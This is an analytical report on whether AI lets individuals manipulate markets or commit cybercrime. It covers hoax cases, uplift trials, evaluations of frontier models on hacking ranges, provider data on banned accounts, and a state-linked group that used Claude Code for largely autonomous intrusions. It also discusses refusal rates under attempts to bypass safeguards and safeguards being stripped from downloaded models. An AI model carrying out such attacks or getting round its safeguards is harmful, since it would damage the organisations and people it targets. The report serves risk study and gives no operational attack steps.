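Mark Jakob carried out one of the most effective market hoaxes on record in August 2000, when he was 23. According to the SEC (2000), he was a community college student who had recently worked for Internet Wire, which distributes press releases. He had sold short 3,000 shares in Emulex, a Californian technology company, at about $80 each, meaning that he sold borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The price rose instead, leaving him with a loss of nearly $100,000.

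The SEC's *Mark S. Jakob* describes how, on 24 August, Jakob used a computer at his college to email his former employer, pretending to act for Emulex, and asked it to issue a press release. The release went out the next morning and falsely stated that Emulex's chief executive had resigned, that the company would restate its earnings and that the SEC was investigating it.

Financial news services repeated the story, and Emulex's shares fell by nearly $61 in 16 minutes. Nasdaq stopped trading in the stock about an hour after the release appeared. The company denied the story, and the shares recovered most of the loss by the end of the day. CNNfn's *Emulex hoax investigated* (2000), published that evening, described the release as the most recent of several internet spoofs.

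Emulex temporarily lost $2.2 billion in market value, but most shareholders didn't sell during those 16 minutes. The SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001) puts investors' losses at $110 million. Jakob made about $241,000 and avoided a loss of about $97,000 on his original bet, so investors lost more than 300 times as much as he gained.

The SEC sued the man behind the Emulex hoax six days after it. He pleaded guilty to securities and wire fraud, and in August 2001 a judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001).

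A chatbot might have saved Jakob an hour of writing, but his main advantage was that he could get a false press release past his former employer, a company whose releases journalists and traders took seriously. He had also already bet that the price would fall.

### A takeover bid that nobody announced

Christopher Woolcott, a 44-year-old from south-east London, used ChatGPT in a much less successful scheme. Between May and November 2024 he bought almost £70,000 of shares in Touchstone Exploration, a Canadian oil and gas company listed in London and Toronto. He bought some in the names of his wife and son. He then used a false name to offer £154 million for the company, about twice what it was worth, on behalf of a private equity firm that didn't exist.

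Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence in court. Woolcott backed up the offer with a forged letter from the bank HSBC, which said the bidder had £217 million in an account and a £100 million credit facility. He also forged a letter in the name of an invented solicitor at a real law firm. He told investigators that he had used ChatGPT "for document templates and guidance", downloaded logos from Google and improvised the signatures.

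ChatGPT's part was therefore fairly small. A template saves a forger from finding a real letter to copy, but Woolcott still had to pose as the people he had invented.

Touchstone's chief executive, Paul Baay, thought the offer was "too good to be true" because it was in cash and at almost double the share price. Colliander (2026) reports in *Lät ChatGPT fejka miljardbud* that the company had already noticed several warning signs when Baay agreed to meet the bidder's representative at a London hotel. Woolcott arrived under a second false name, put on a Boston accent and pressed the company to announce the bid.

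Touchstone didn't announce the bid. Woolcott had also joined an online group of Touchstone investors, where he meant to leak the news, but there is no report that he did. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, investigated the case. The FCA's *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences* explains that he stood to benefit if the market heard about the bid and the share price rose. If his shares had doubled in value, he would have made about £70,000. The bid had no known effect on the price.

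Investigators linked three phone numbers, supposedly belonging to different people, to a single handset. A parking payment placed Woolcott's car near the shop where he had posted the documents. He pleaded guilty to one count of fraud and three of forgery. According to the FCA's *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026), he received a two-year prison sentence, suspended for two years. He must also do 200 hours of unpaid work and pay just over £4,600 in costs.

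His lawyer told the court that he had been trying to win back money he had lost on Touchstone shares. Jakob, too, had been losing money on the company he targeted, Emulex. Neither man chose his target for its importance to the wider economy.

A fake bid can also move a price without earning the bidder anything. In November 2023 Jonathan Larmore, an American property investor, announced an offer for 51% of the shares that minority investors held in the office-rental company WeWork, and the share price more than doubled in after-hours trading. But the announcement came out later than he had planned, after the options he had bought had expired. Colliander notes that Larmore made no money and still got five years in prison.

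### Seventeen articles about soda ash

Sun Zheyuan (孙哲元), a private investor in the Chinese city of Chengdu, traded futures in soda ash, a chemical used to make glass. In November 2023 he used AI to turn online rumours about a producer in Inner Mongolia into 17 false articles, which he posted on an account he controlled on a platform run by the internet company Baidu. He made money, but it isn't clear how much of it came from the articles.

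According to the China Securities Journal's summary of the regulator's decision, *用AI编造“小作文”，监管出手重罚* (2026), Sun posted four articles on 28 November claiming that a boiler failure had halted production and that repairs would take at least six months. Two days later he posted 13 more in 42 minutes, claiming that an earthquake had damaged the plant.

By the day after each batch, people had opened the first four articles 2,061 times and the next 13 articles 6,733 times. One article got 1,749 of the first batch's reads, and the other three averaged about 100 each. Publishing more articles helped more in the second batch, where the most popular article got 2,219 reads and the other 12 got two thirds of the total. But fewer than 9,000 reads is a small audience for 17 articles, and some readers probably opened more than one.

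A few readers took the stories seriously. Some investors asked the company whether they were true, and at least one reported Sun to an official hotline. The company sent him a lawyer's letter telling him to stop.

Sun made just over 85,000 yuan (about $12,000) from soda ash futures while he was spreading the stories. In August 2026 the Sichuan securities regulator confiscated the money and fined him another 400,000 yuan. He argued that the articles had not affected the market, that his profit did not come from them, and that he had a long-term mental illness. The regulator rejected all three arguments. It counted any profit from futures trading during the offence as an illegal gain.

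That is a reasonable rule for punishing people, but it doesn't show that the articles moved the price. The published accounts give no figure for any change in soda ash prices. If the price was going to rise anyway, Sun would have made the same 85,000 yuan without the articles.

AI probably saved him several hours of typing, which was useful but not decisive. *重罚！用AI批量编造“小作文”获利八万五* (王, 2026) describes an earlier case from the same market. A trader called Wang Yongfeng took a real news report about iron ore regulation, replaced the key words with "soda ash" and passed it off as a new policy. This took so little work that AI could hardly have made it much easier. He was fined 200,000 yuan.

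Chinese officials think AI has made the problem worse. Reuters' *China to crack down on stock market fake news* reports that the national regulator plans to work with the police and internet authorities against false stock news, which state media said AI was making easier to spread. A commentary on Sun's case, 每日经济新闻's *3年前用AI编造“小作文”获利8.5万，“95后”投资者被罚没48.5万！* (2026), adds that AI models might pick up such stories and repeat them to investors who ask about a company, but it gives no example. If this happened, a falsehood posted on an obscure account could reach people through a chatbot they trusted, which is what Sun's scheme most lacked.

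### The Pentagon image

On 22 May 2023, a fake image that seemed to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter and briefly affected a whole market. Experts who looked at the image thought it was probably AI-generated. It spread partly through accounts with blue ticks, which had once shown that Twitter had checked who was behind an account, but by then anyone could buy one. One of these accounts used Bloomberg's name but had no connection to the company.

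The S&P 500 fell by around 0.2–0.3% and recovered within minutes, before the local fire department publicly denied that there had been an explosion. The companies in the index were worth around $35 trillion at the time, so a 0.2% fall took about $70 billion off their value on paper. That is more than 30 times what Emulex lost, but Emulex's shares lost more than half their value, while most people who owned the index would not have noticed the dip.

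A false report made without AI had moved the same index further ten years earlier. In April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.9%, or $136 billion, and again recovered within minutes. The hackers posted only a sentence or so of text, with no picture, but it came from the account of an organisation that traders relied on.

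Two cases can't prove the channel made the difference. Traders may have become more careful after 2013, and the news was different. But the explanation fits the Emulex hoax, in which a plain press release did great damage because it came through a service people trusted.

Nobody has publicly identified the person who made the Pentagon image or shown that anyone planned to profit from it. Profiting would have been difficult. Making $100,000 would have taken a $50 million futures bet, which would have required $2.5 million even with a deposit of only 5%. The trader would also have had to close the bet within a few minutes, without knowing when the price would turn.

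### Andrew Left's audience

Andrew Left, a stock analyst and trader, made far more money than anyone in the AI cases. He relied on an audience he reached by often appearing on American cable news and posting his recommendations on social media. In June 2026 a jury in Los Angeles convicted him over a scheme that made more than $21 million.

The Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme* describes how Left's scheme worked. He bet on a company's shares going up or down, then published misleading commentary claiming that the market had mispriced them. Before publishing, he placed orders to trade against his own advice, and he quickly closed his bet when his followers reacted. He also presented himself as independent, with no financial conflicts of interest.

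Left's scheme relied on people paying attention to him. When the SEC sued him in 2024, it alleged that share prices moved by more than 12% on average after his recommendations. A beginner with a chatbot could now produce a report that looks just as professional, but hardly anyone would trade on it. Left made well over a thousand times as much as Sun, who used AI and published 17 articles.

AI might help someone build a following faster, for instance by writing daily posts. It would still take time, and the account would need to be right often enough for people to keep reading. Left also had enough money to profit from brief price movements. The jury convicted him on 13 counts, and he faced up to 25 years in prison, with sentencing set for 31 August.

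### Whether one person can endanger the whole market

| Case | AI's part | Channel | Effect on price | Known gain | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakob | None | Press-release service, then financial news | Emulex more than halved, then mostly recovered that day | About $241,000 | The email and his trades |
| Woolcott | Templates and guidance | None, as the company kept quiet | None known | None | Phone records, a parking payment |
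| Sun | Wrote 17 articles | His own account | Not established | About $12,000 | Platform data and his futures account |
| Pentagon image | Probably made the picture | Accounts with paid blue ticks | Index down 0.2–0.3% for minutes | None known | Nobody publicly identified |
| Left | None reported | Television and social media | Short-lived moves in single stocks | More than $21 million | Trades against his own advice |

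These cases don't support the claim that AI has made individuals a danger to markets as a whole. The two men who used AI for profit made about $12,000 between them, and the only effect on an index was over in minutes. Jakob and Left made much more without AI. The comparison is a little unfair, because people remember old hoaxes that worked and forget the failures, whereas Woolcott's failure is recent and made the news partly because of ChatGPT.

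Caution is also warranted because the known cases may be the clumsy ones. Woolcott wrote to a public company from an AOL address and said that malware had disabled his work email. A more careful person might spread a believable rumour, make a small profit and never attract attention. If a minor share falls by 5% and recovers, investigators may not look for the cause, or may not find it.

However, some very small cases do come to light. 王 reports that the Beijing regulator fined two bloggers 200,000 and 250,000 yuan over false stories about a company's chip orders, though each had made less than 200 yuan from them. 每日经济新闻 points out that writing with AI, posting online and trading all leave digital records. It also reports that the national regulator's 2025 total was 701 cases, 19 of which involved fabricated market rumours and similar offences. Those 19 cases show that rumours are a regular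 problem in China, but they don't show how many cases involved AI or how many others the regulator missed.

Missed cases matter less for the question about whole markets, because a hoax that knocked 5% off the S&P 500 would be obvious even if nobody caught the person responsible. Whoever made the Pentagon image is still unknown, but the dip was reported around the world the same day. On that question, the absence of any large, lasting fall caused by an AI-made falsehood is therefore better evidence than the small number of convictions.

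Someone who wanted to do damage and didn't care about profit would be harder to catch, because investigators would have no suspicious trades to follow. Such a person could also skip the last two steps and would need no money. But they would still have to get a false story believed and widely repeated, and traders would have to keep believing it long enough for it to do lasting harm.

A correction also protects share prices better than it protects banks. Once investors learn that a rumour was false, they can buy the shares back. A bank that has paid out its cash to frightened customers may be in trouble even if the rumour was false. In June 2014 anonymous messages helped set off a run on First Investment Bank in Bulgaria, and customers withdrew around €400 million in a day. The bank survived with government support. Another large Bulgarian bank had collapsed a week earlier, so people had good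 reason to be nervous, and the messages were believable without AI.

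## What controlled trials measure about novices with AI

In every real case of AI-assisted crime, investigators can see what someone did with AI but not what that person would have done without it. For example, nobody knows whether the Japanese schoolboy who attacked the streaming service Bandai Channel could have written his program without ChatGPT.

A randomised trial gets round the problem by comparing groups. Researchers recruit people, decide by lot who gets AI, and set everyone the same tasks. The lottery spreads skill, patience and motivation roughly evenly between the groups, so a big difference in results probably comes from the AI. Uplift is then a subtraction:

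*uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI*

If 30 of 100 beginners finish a task with AI and 20 of 100 finish it without, uplift is 10 percentage points.

Random assignment matters more than the number of participants when measuring how much AI helps. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition in which 120 teams with AI agents did significantly better than 958 teams without them. But nobody assigned the agents to teams at random, and people who enter a hacking contest with an AI agent may well be better hackers to begin with, in which case some of their lead did not come from AI.

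### The RAND trial

The main trial on hacking is by Aguirre and colleagues at RAND. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, commissioned it to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted three attack chains, exercises that run from the start of an attack to its end. Half of the participants had AI tools. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

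AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than one time in 20. Small trials often miss real effects by this standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 of 40 novices finish a task with AI and 8 of 40 finish it without. Chance would produce a gap of at least that size, 17.5 points, about one time in 12, so the result isn't significant. The data would be consistent with AI doing anything from lowering the completion rate by 2 points to raising it by 37. With four times as many people and the same percentages, the range would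 narrow to a gain of 8 to 27 points, and the result would be significant.

The RAND trial makes it unlikely that AI had a huge effect on novices' success, at least on the easiest chain, because even a small trial would almost certainly have detected a rise from 10% to 90%. It doesn't rule out a smaller benefit.

The 18-point figure is also likely to be partly luck, because it is the largest of at least six uncertain estimates from two skill groups and three chains. The apparent advantage of novices over technical participants is even less certain, because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers. Aguirre and colleagues say only that it may reflect "skill-levelling", the tendency of AI to help weaker performers most.

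In NeuroGrid, by contrast, experienced teams gained a lot from AI agents and less skilled teams did worse, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Both results may be right, because a chatbot can explain a basic idea to anyone, while an agent needs a user who notices when it goes wrong. But NeuroGrid is weaker evidence about what AI caused, because its teams chose their own tools.

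We can learn little about uplift from the harder chains, because a trial can't measure a difference between two groups that both fail. The groups are also too small to rule out rare successes. If none of 78 people finishes an exercise, the true success rate could still be nearly 4%. At that rate, a single criminal would probably fail, but 10,000 people would have almost 400 successes. A trial of 157 people is therefore too small to show whether novices with AI threaten systemic targets, where one success might be enough.

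Novices who completed a challenge did it 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Neither speedup was statistically significant, and both cover only people who finished. AI may have helped some slow workers finish who would otherwise have given up. Their times would raise the AI group's average time and make the measured speedup smaller than the real one.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-ups, which would be about 16 people. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, as the public would have used them.

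### Why early help can matter

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to keep going, rather than making them better at every step.

Help at the start can considerably change how many people finish. In another example with invented numbers, 100 novices face four steps. Without AI, 40 pass the first step and 70% of those left pass each later one, so about 14 finish. If AI only doubles the number who pass the first step, about 27 finish. But if the last step defeats 98% of the people who reach it, fewer than one in 100 finishes with or without AI, which would look much like RAND's harder chains.

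Persistence probably matters more outside a trial. Participants had eight hours, but someone with a grudge has months and can try again after a failed attempt. Someone who is merely curious can quit after ten minutes, and AI that keeps them going might produce an attacker who would not otherwise have existed. RAND advises companies to prepare for attackers who give up less easily.

### How quickly the result aged

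The participants used chatbots. By the time RAND published the trial in May 2026, agents were on sale.

After the trial, Sperisen and three colleagues who had also worked on it tried the same exercises with Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each exercise in under an hour. Its instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person had to step in only when a process froze. In one case, a model found traces of another model's earlier attack on the same system and used them to save time. RAND's researchers point out that real attackers could benefit in the same way if a company cleaned up badly after a break-in.

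RAND concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these exercises. This is probably right for most people who can follow instructions, but the researchers inferred it from running the agent themselves, without recruiting a new group of novices.

AISI has tried to measure how fast models are improving by tracking the length of hacking tasks they can complete. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and the following February that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Two later models beat both trends. At 4.7 months per doubling, tasks would get about ten times longer in the 16 months from August 2025 to December 2026. Randomised trials struggle to keep up with this pace. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people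 who run such studies. The remedies they collected include shared libraries of standard tasks, so that each team doesn't have to build its own.

### Models attacking alone

Most of the newer evidence comes from models working without human help on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

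In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises on single skills. No model could solve any of these exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the attempt did little to test its knowledge of machinery. The Decoder reported that a later version completed both ranges.

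These networks had no staff watching for intruders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but that the tests couldn't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The range has much stronger protection, and nobody planted a way in for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

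| Exercise | AI | Complete solutions | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's trial exercises | Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 | All | No active defenders |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs, later version 6 of 10 | No active defenders |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None at first, later version 3 of 10 | No active defenders |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Automated protection, nobody responding |
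| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | Automated protection, nobody responding |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automated protection, nobody responding |

The cost was well within an individual's means. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. RAND's scale allows a professional working alone $10,000, which would pay for about 60 typical GPT-6.2 Astra runs.

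In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) lists AISI's own reservations about the test. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. Software on the network could block some attacks, but no person or AI responded to them. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use.

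The lack of responders matters most for judging real attacks. Fifteen hours is a long time to be inside a company's network if somebody is looking for intruders, and acting on one alert could end the attack. Companies that nobody monitors at night or on weekends, including many small suppliers, have less of this protection.

AISI said the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, the lowest level at which the company's policy mentions catastrophe caused by unilateral actors. OpenAI still sells both models with safeguards on, so the safeguards matter most for judging what the public can do with them. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

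Real software is in some ways a harder test than a simulated network. The company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real programs and devices. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", even though GPT-6 Astra solved every completed run of AISI's hardest range.

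Safeguards protect less when people can download the model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November with one that Anthropic released in June. They did about equally well on three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones, though neither completed the hardest range. AISI notes that users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards and that its developer can't recall it. If open-weight models stay about five months behind, models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could be available without safeguards in the spring of 2027.

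### How big a jump Mythos Preview was

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it considered the model dangerous, and sceptics suspected the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence on the model's ability to find flaws in software and to develop exploits, which means working out how to use a known flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't.

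The jump in exploit development was real. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months, so the model was almost certainly ahead, but by an uncertain amount. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

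The sceptics had a reasonable point, because some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5. At the end of April, the programmer Simon Willison linked to AISI's evaluation, noting that it had found the two models comparable and that anyone could use GPT-5.5 (Willison 2026). Epoch AI found that the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better at developing exploits. Still, GPT-5.5 was itself ahead of schedule.

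The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free usage to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with equal funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on its code.

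Epoch AI thinks the model is better at finding flaws mainly because it raises fewer false alarms and more reliably identifies which flaws are serious. That could especially help novices, who might spend weeks on a list of 50 possible flaws when an expert could look at it and discard the 45 useless ones. Exploit development matters to novices too, since criminals mostly reuse flaws that other people have found, and turning a published flaw into a working attack used to take a programmer.

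### Why a model's score is not a novice's uplift

A solo score measures how often a model succeeds when researchers set it up, give it a clear goal and leave it running. A model with a high solo score can still give users little uplift if they ask the wrong questions, ignore good advice or give up. Uplift can also be low because users didn't need the help. An expert who already succeeds 90% of the time may gain little from a model that does the same.

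A model that scores poorly when tested alone can still help novices a lot. If it fails most complete attacks but explains the one step where beginners always get stuck, they may be able to do the rest themselves.

AI models were doing better and better on biology exams, but nobody knew whether they made people more capable than the internet alone did. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this question, in which 153 novices attempted practical laboratory work. Only 5.2% of those with AI (about four people) completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet (about five). The AI users probably got further through the individual tasks, but using models with high exam scores did not make them competent laboratory workers.

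Hacking differs from laboratory work because an AI agent can do nearly all of it. A novice using a chatbot still has to type commands and understand errors, just as a novice in a laboratory has to handle the equipment. An agent can handle the commands and errors itself, so the novice's success rate should be closer to the model's own.

Novices using an AI agent won't necessarily succeed as often as the agent does alone. As an invented example, suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time when researchers run it, 70% of novices can install it and give it a sensible goal, and safeguards stop half of those. Then 90% × 70% × 50%, or about 32%, succeed. If 5% would have succeeded without AI, the uplift is about 27 percentage points. For an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, the same calculation gives a 63% success rate and an uplift of 58 points. This example illustrates why safeguards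 and the user's basic competence matter more as solo scores approach 100%.

A person can also make an agent more successful, for example by telling it to abandon a dead end. AISI said human steering could improve on its Zero Energy results, but it didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

No published trial appears to have tested novices using late-2026 agents against defenders who were trying to stop them. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders, but warn that these cost much more to build and that their results depend on how good the defenders are. The RAND trial remains the best evidence on what novices did with 2025 chatbots, and it probably understates what they could do with agents now.

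## What provider records and criminal forums show about who benefits

Volunteers in a trial may not behave like criminals. Four other sources cover people closer to real crime: accounts an AI company banned, conversations on criminal forums, logs attackers left behind, and published reports of attacks. These sources seem to conflict on whether AI mostly helps beginners or people who already had skills.

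### Riskier requests at every level of skill

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The median user had used AI for 16 of the hacking techniques listed in ATT&CK, a standard catalogue.

Most of these people wanted help with preparation. About two thirds used AI to develop malicious software, while only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others in a victim's network). Some of the others may have done this without AI, and Anthropic may have banned some before they got that far.

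Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the intended harm, and how much damage the user did or could have done. Formulas for expected harm usually multiply their factors instead, so an attack with no chance of success counts as zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each part is worth up to 33 points. A criminal who builds dangerous software with AI but has no known victim might get 30 for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. The sum is 60, but the score would be 0 if the parts were multiplied. Adding makes sense for a company that wants to catch people before they do damage. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

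The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise, but it could in principle explain all of it. If Anthropic had become about two and a half times as good at catching riskier users and no better at catching others, the share would have risen this much even if criminals had not changed what they did.

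Some separate evidence suggests that behaviour changed. From the first half to the second, the use of AI to look for accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, and its use to build attack tools fell by 12%. These shifts are in the same direction as the scores, but much smaller.

Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score before making this comparison, since otherwise they would have been comparing skill partly with itself.

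They conclude that attackers are moving toward riskier activities without having to become more skilled. The data do suggest that unskilled people often get AI to help with the same dangerous tasks as experts. But a high score doesn't require a successful attack, so the scores don't show whether unskilled people can make good use of that help.

The choice of accounts could also make skill look less important than it is. Anthropic included only banned users whose activity it could see in enough detail. It might notice an expert for many reasons, but a beginner would probably have to ask for something alarming to get banned. The beginners in the sample would therefore look riskier than beginners in general.

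The phone company Verizon used an earlier version of the same data in its annual report on data breaches. Fewer than 2.5% of the actions that involved AI used uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget. In May, Verizon concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", but warned that this judgement might already be out of date, according to CGTN (2026).

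### A state-linked group with the highest score

One attacker in Anthropic's data, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and links to the Chinese state, scored the full 100. According to the AI Incident Database, the group went after roughly 30 targets before Anthropic detected and blocked it. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) records that Claude Code did 80–90% of the tactical hacking work. Guru and colleagues report that the group got into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

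The group used AI for 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than several low-risk users. It stood out for its scaffolding, the software around a model that lets the model carry out one step after another. Claude mostly did the group's work itself, while most other users had it write code or give advice.

A state-linked group ran this operation, so it isn't evidence about individuals. Some outsiders also doubted how well it worked, and Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal that suggested a high failure rate.

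But individuals no longer have to build their own scaffolding. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, counted 154 free programs that direct AI agents to carry out attacks or security tests. Fourteen of them had turned up in real attacks, and seven had links to confirmed breaches. GTG-1002 developed its own scaffolding in 2025, while the hacker who attacked more than 1,200 websites in October 2026 could download Cairn for free.

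### What forum members got out of AI

Hughes and colleagues searched a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads dated between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025 that contained at least one word from a list of AI-related terms. The list included "model" and "prompt", so many of the threads had little to do with hacking.

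The researchers read about 3,200 threads closely. A language model had picked out around 2,600 of these because they seemed to discuss AI-assisted programming, and the researchers chose the other 600 at random or by topic. The smaller group showed that forum members used AI far more often for purposes other than programming, which would have looked like the main use if the researchers had read only the threads the model picked.

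Beginners got little out of AI tools. Sellers advertised "dark AI", chatbots supposedly made for crime, and many people asked for free access. But Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that novices had learned to hack or built working tools this way. People claiming to have developed one of these products eventually admitted that anyone could get the same results from ordinary models.

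People who could already program saved time. They used chatbots much as they had used web searches and cheat sheets, often for their day jobs or hobbies. Several warned that someone who doesn't understand the code won't know which part has broken or what to ask the chatbot to fix.

The most successful uses were in spam and low-profit fraud. Forum members used AI to fill blogs that earned advertising money, write e-books, run social media bots and keep up conversations in romance scams. Many of these schemes earned only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual work. Some also lost money because of AI. Google's AI summaries took visitors away from the spam blogs, and romance scammers complained that lonely people were talking to chatbots instead.

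Hughes and colleagues extended their collection to July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read another 575. Claude had become a normal programming tool on the forums, but beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. People would announce that they had finished a project with AI, then complain that they couldn't make money from it.

The language model had picked 548 of those 575 threads, so the update is weak evidence of how common AI programming had become. It is better evidence about beginners, because successful ones should have turned up in threads about programming with AI, and few did.

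The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* says that other researchers reviewed the findings before a workshop in June 2026. They can't have reviewed the complete update, because it includes data from July.

Hughes and colleagues also treat the lack of AI-based tools and tutorials for sale as evidence that AI has not produced big gains, because people sold tools and tutorials based on earlier methods. This is a good argument about the trade as a whole, since sellers need customers, but a weaker one about someone who works alone and has no reason to share a profitable method.

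AI could make this problem worse. People go to forums for code, advice and accomplices, and someone who gets code and advice from AI agents has less reason to post. The individuals who gain most from AI might therefore be the least visible in this data. Hughes and colleagues point out that the study also leaves out invitation-only groups.

### Vibercrime and the stand-alone complex

Hughes and colleagues describe two ways AI could change cybercrime. They call the milder one "vibercrime", after "vibe coding", which means making software by describing what you want and paying little attention to the code. In this scenario, skilled criminals work somewhat faster and more beginners join in, but the business stays much the same, with separate sellers still supplying the parts of a crime.

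The more extreme scenario is the "stand-alone complex", a name from the Japanese animated series *Ghost in the Shell*. In this scenario, somebody packages AI agents that work together as a criminal gang. One person could buy the package and leave it to do much of what specialists, administrators and other accomplices do now. Some human work would remain, because the tools would break and other criminals would compete for the same infected computers.

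Both scenarios would make the lone hacker more prominent and let a criminal business run with far fewer staff, which could increase one person's leverage. In vibercrime, someone still has to guide AI tools through each job, while in the stand-alone complex, agents would run much of the operation.

Activity on the forums looked more like vibercrime than the stand-alone complex. Hughes and colleagues found no market for AI services that would run a booter, manage infected computers or cash out the proceeds. They saw only hints of the stand-alone complex, mostly among people running large numbers of bots on social media and advertising platforms.

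The October 2026 website campaign is closer to the stand-alone complex, because free software coordinated agents that did nearly all of the technical work. But nobody has shown that the agents sold anything or collected any money, which a gang in a box would also have to do.

Ben Collier and the other researchers were more worried about the targets. In the university's statement, they warned that companies and the public are adopting badly secured AI systems, which could let criminals carry out catastrophic attacks with little skill. If they are right, individuals could gain leverage without AI improving their own abilities.

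### What attackers' logs show about skill

Programs such as Claude Code save what the user types to a log on the computer where they run. Talos, Cisco's security research arm, collected such logs and related files from a range of attackers and security testers in 2026. It concluded that a person's existing skill largely determined what they could achieve with AI.

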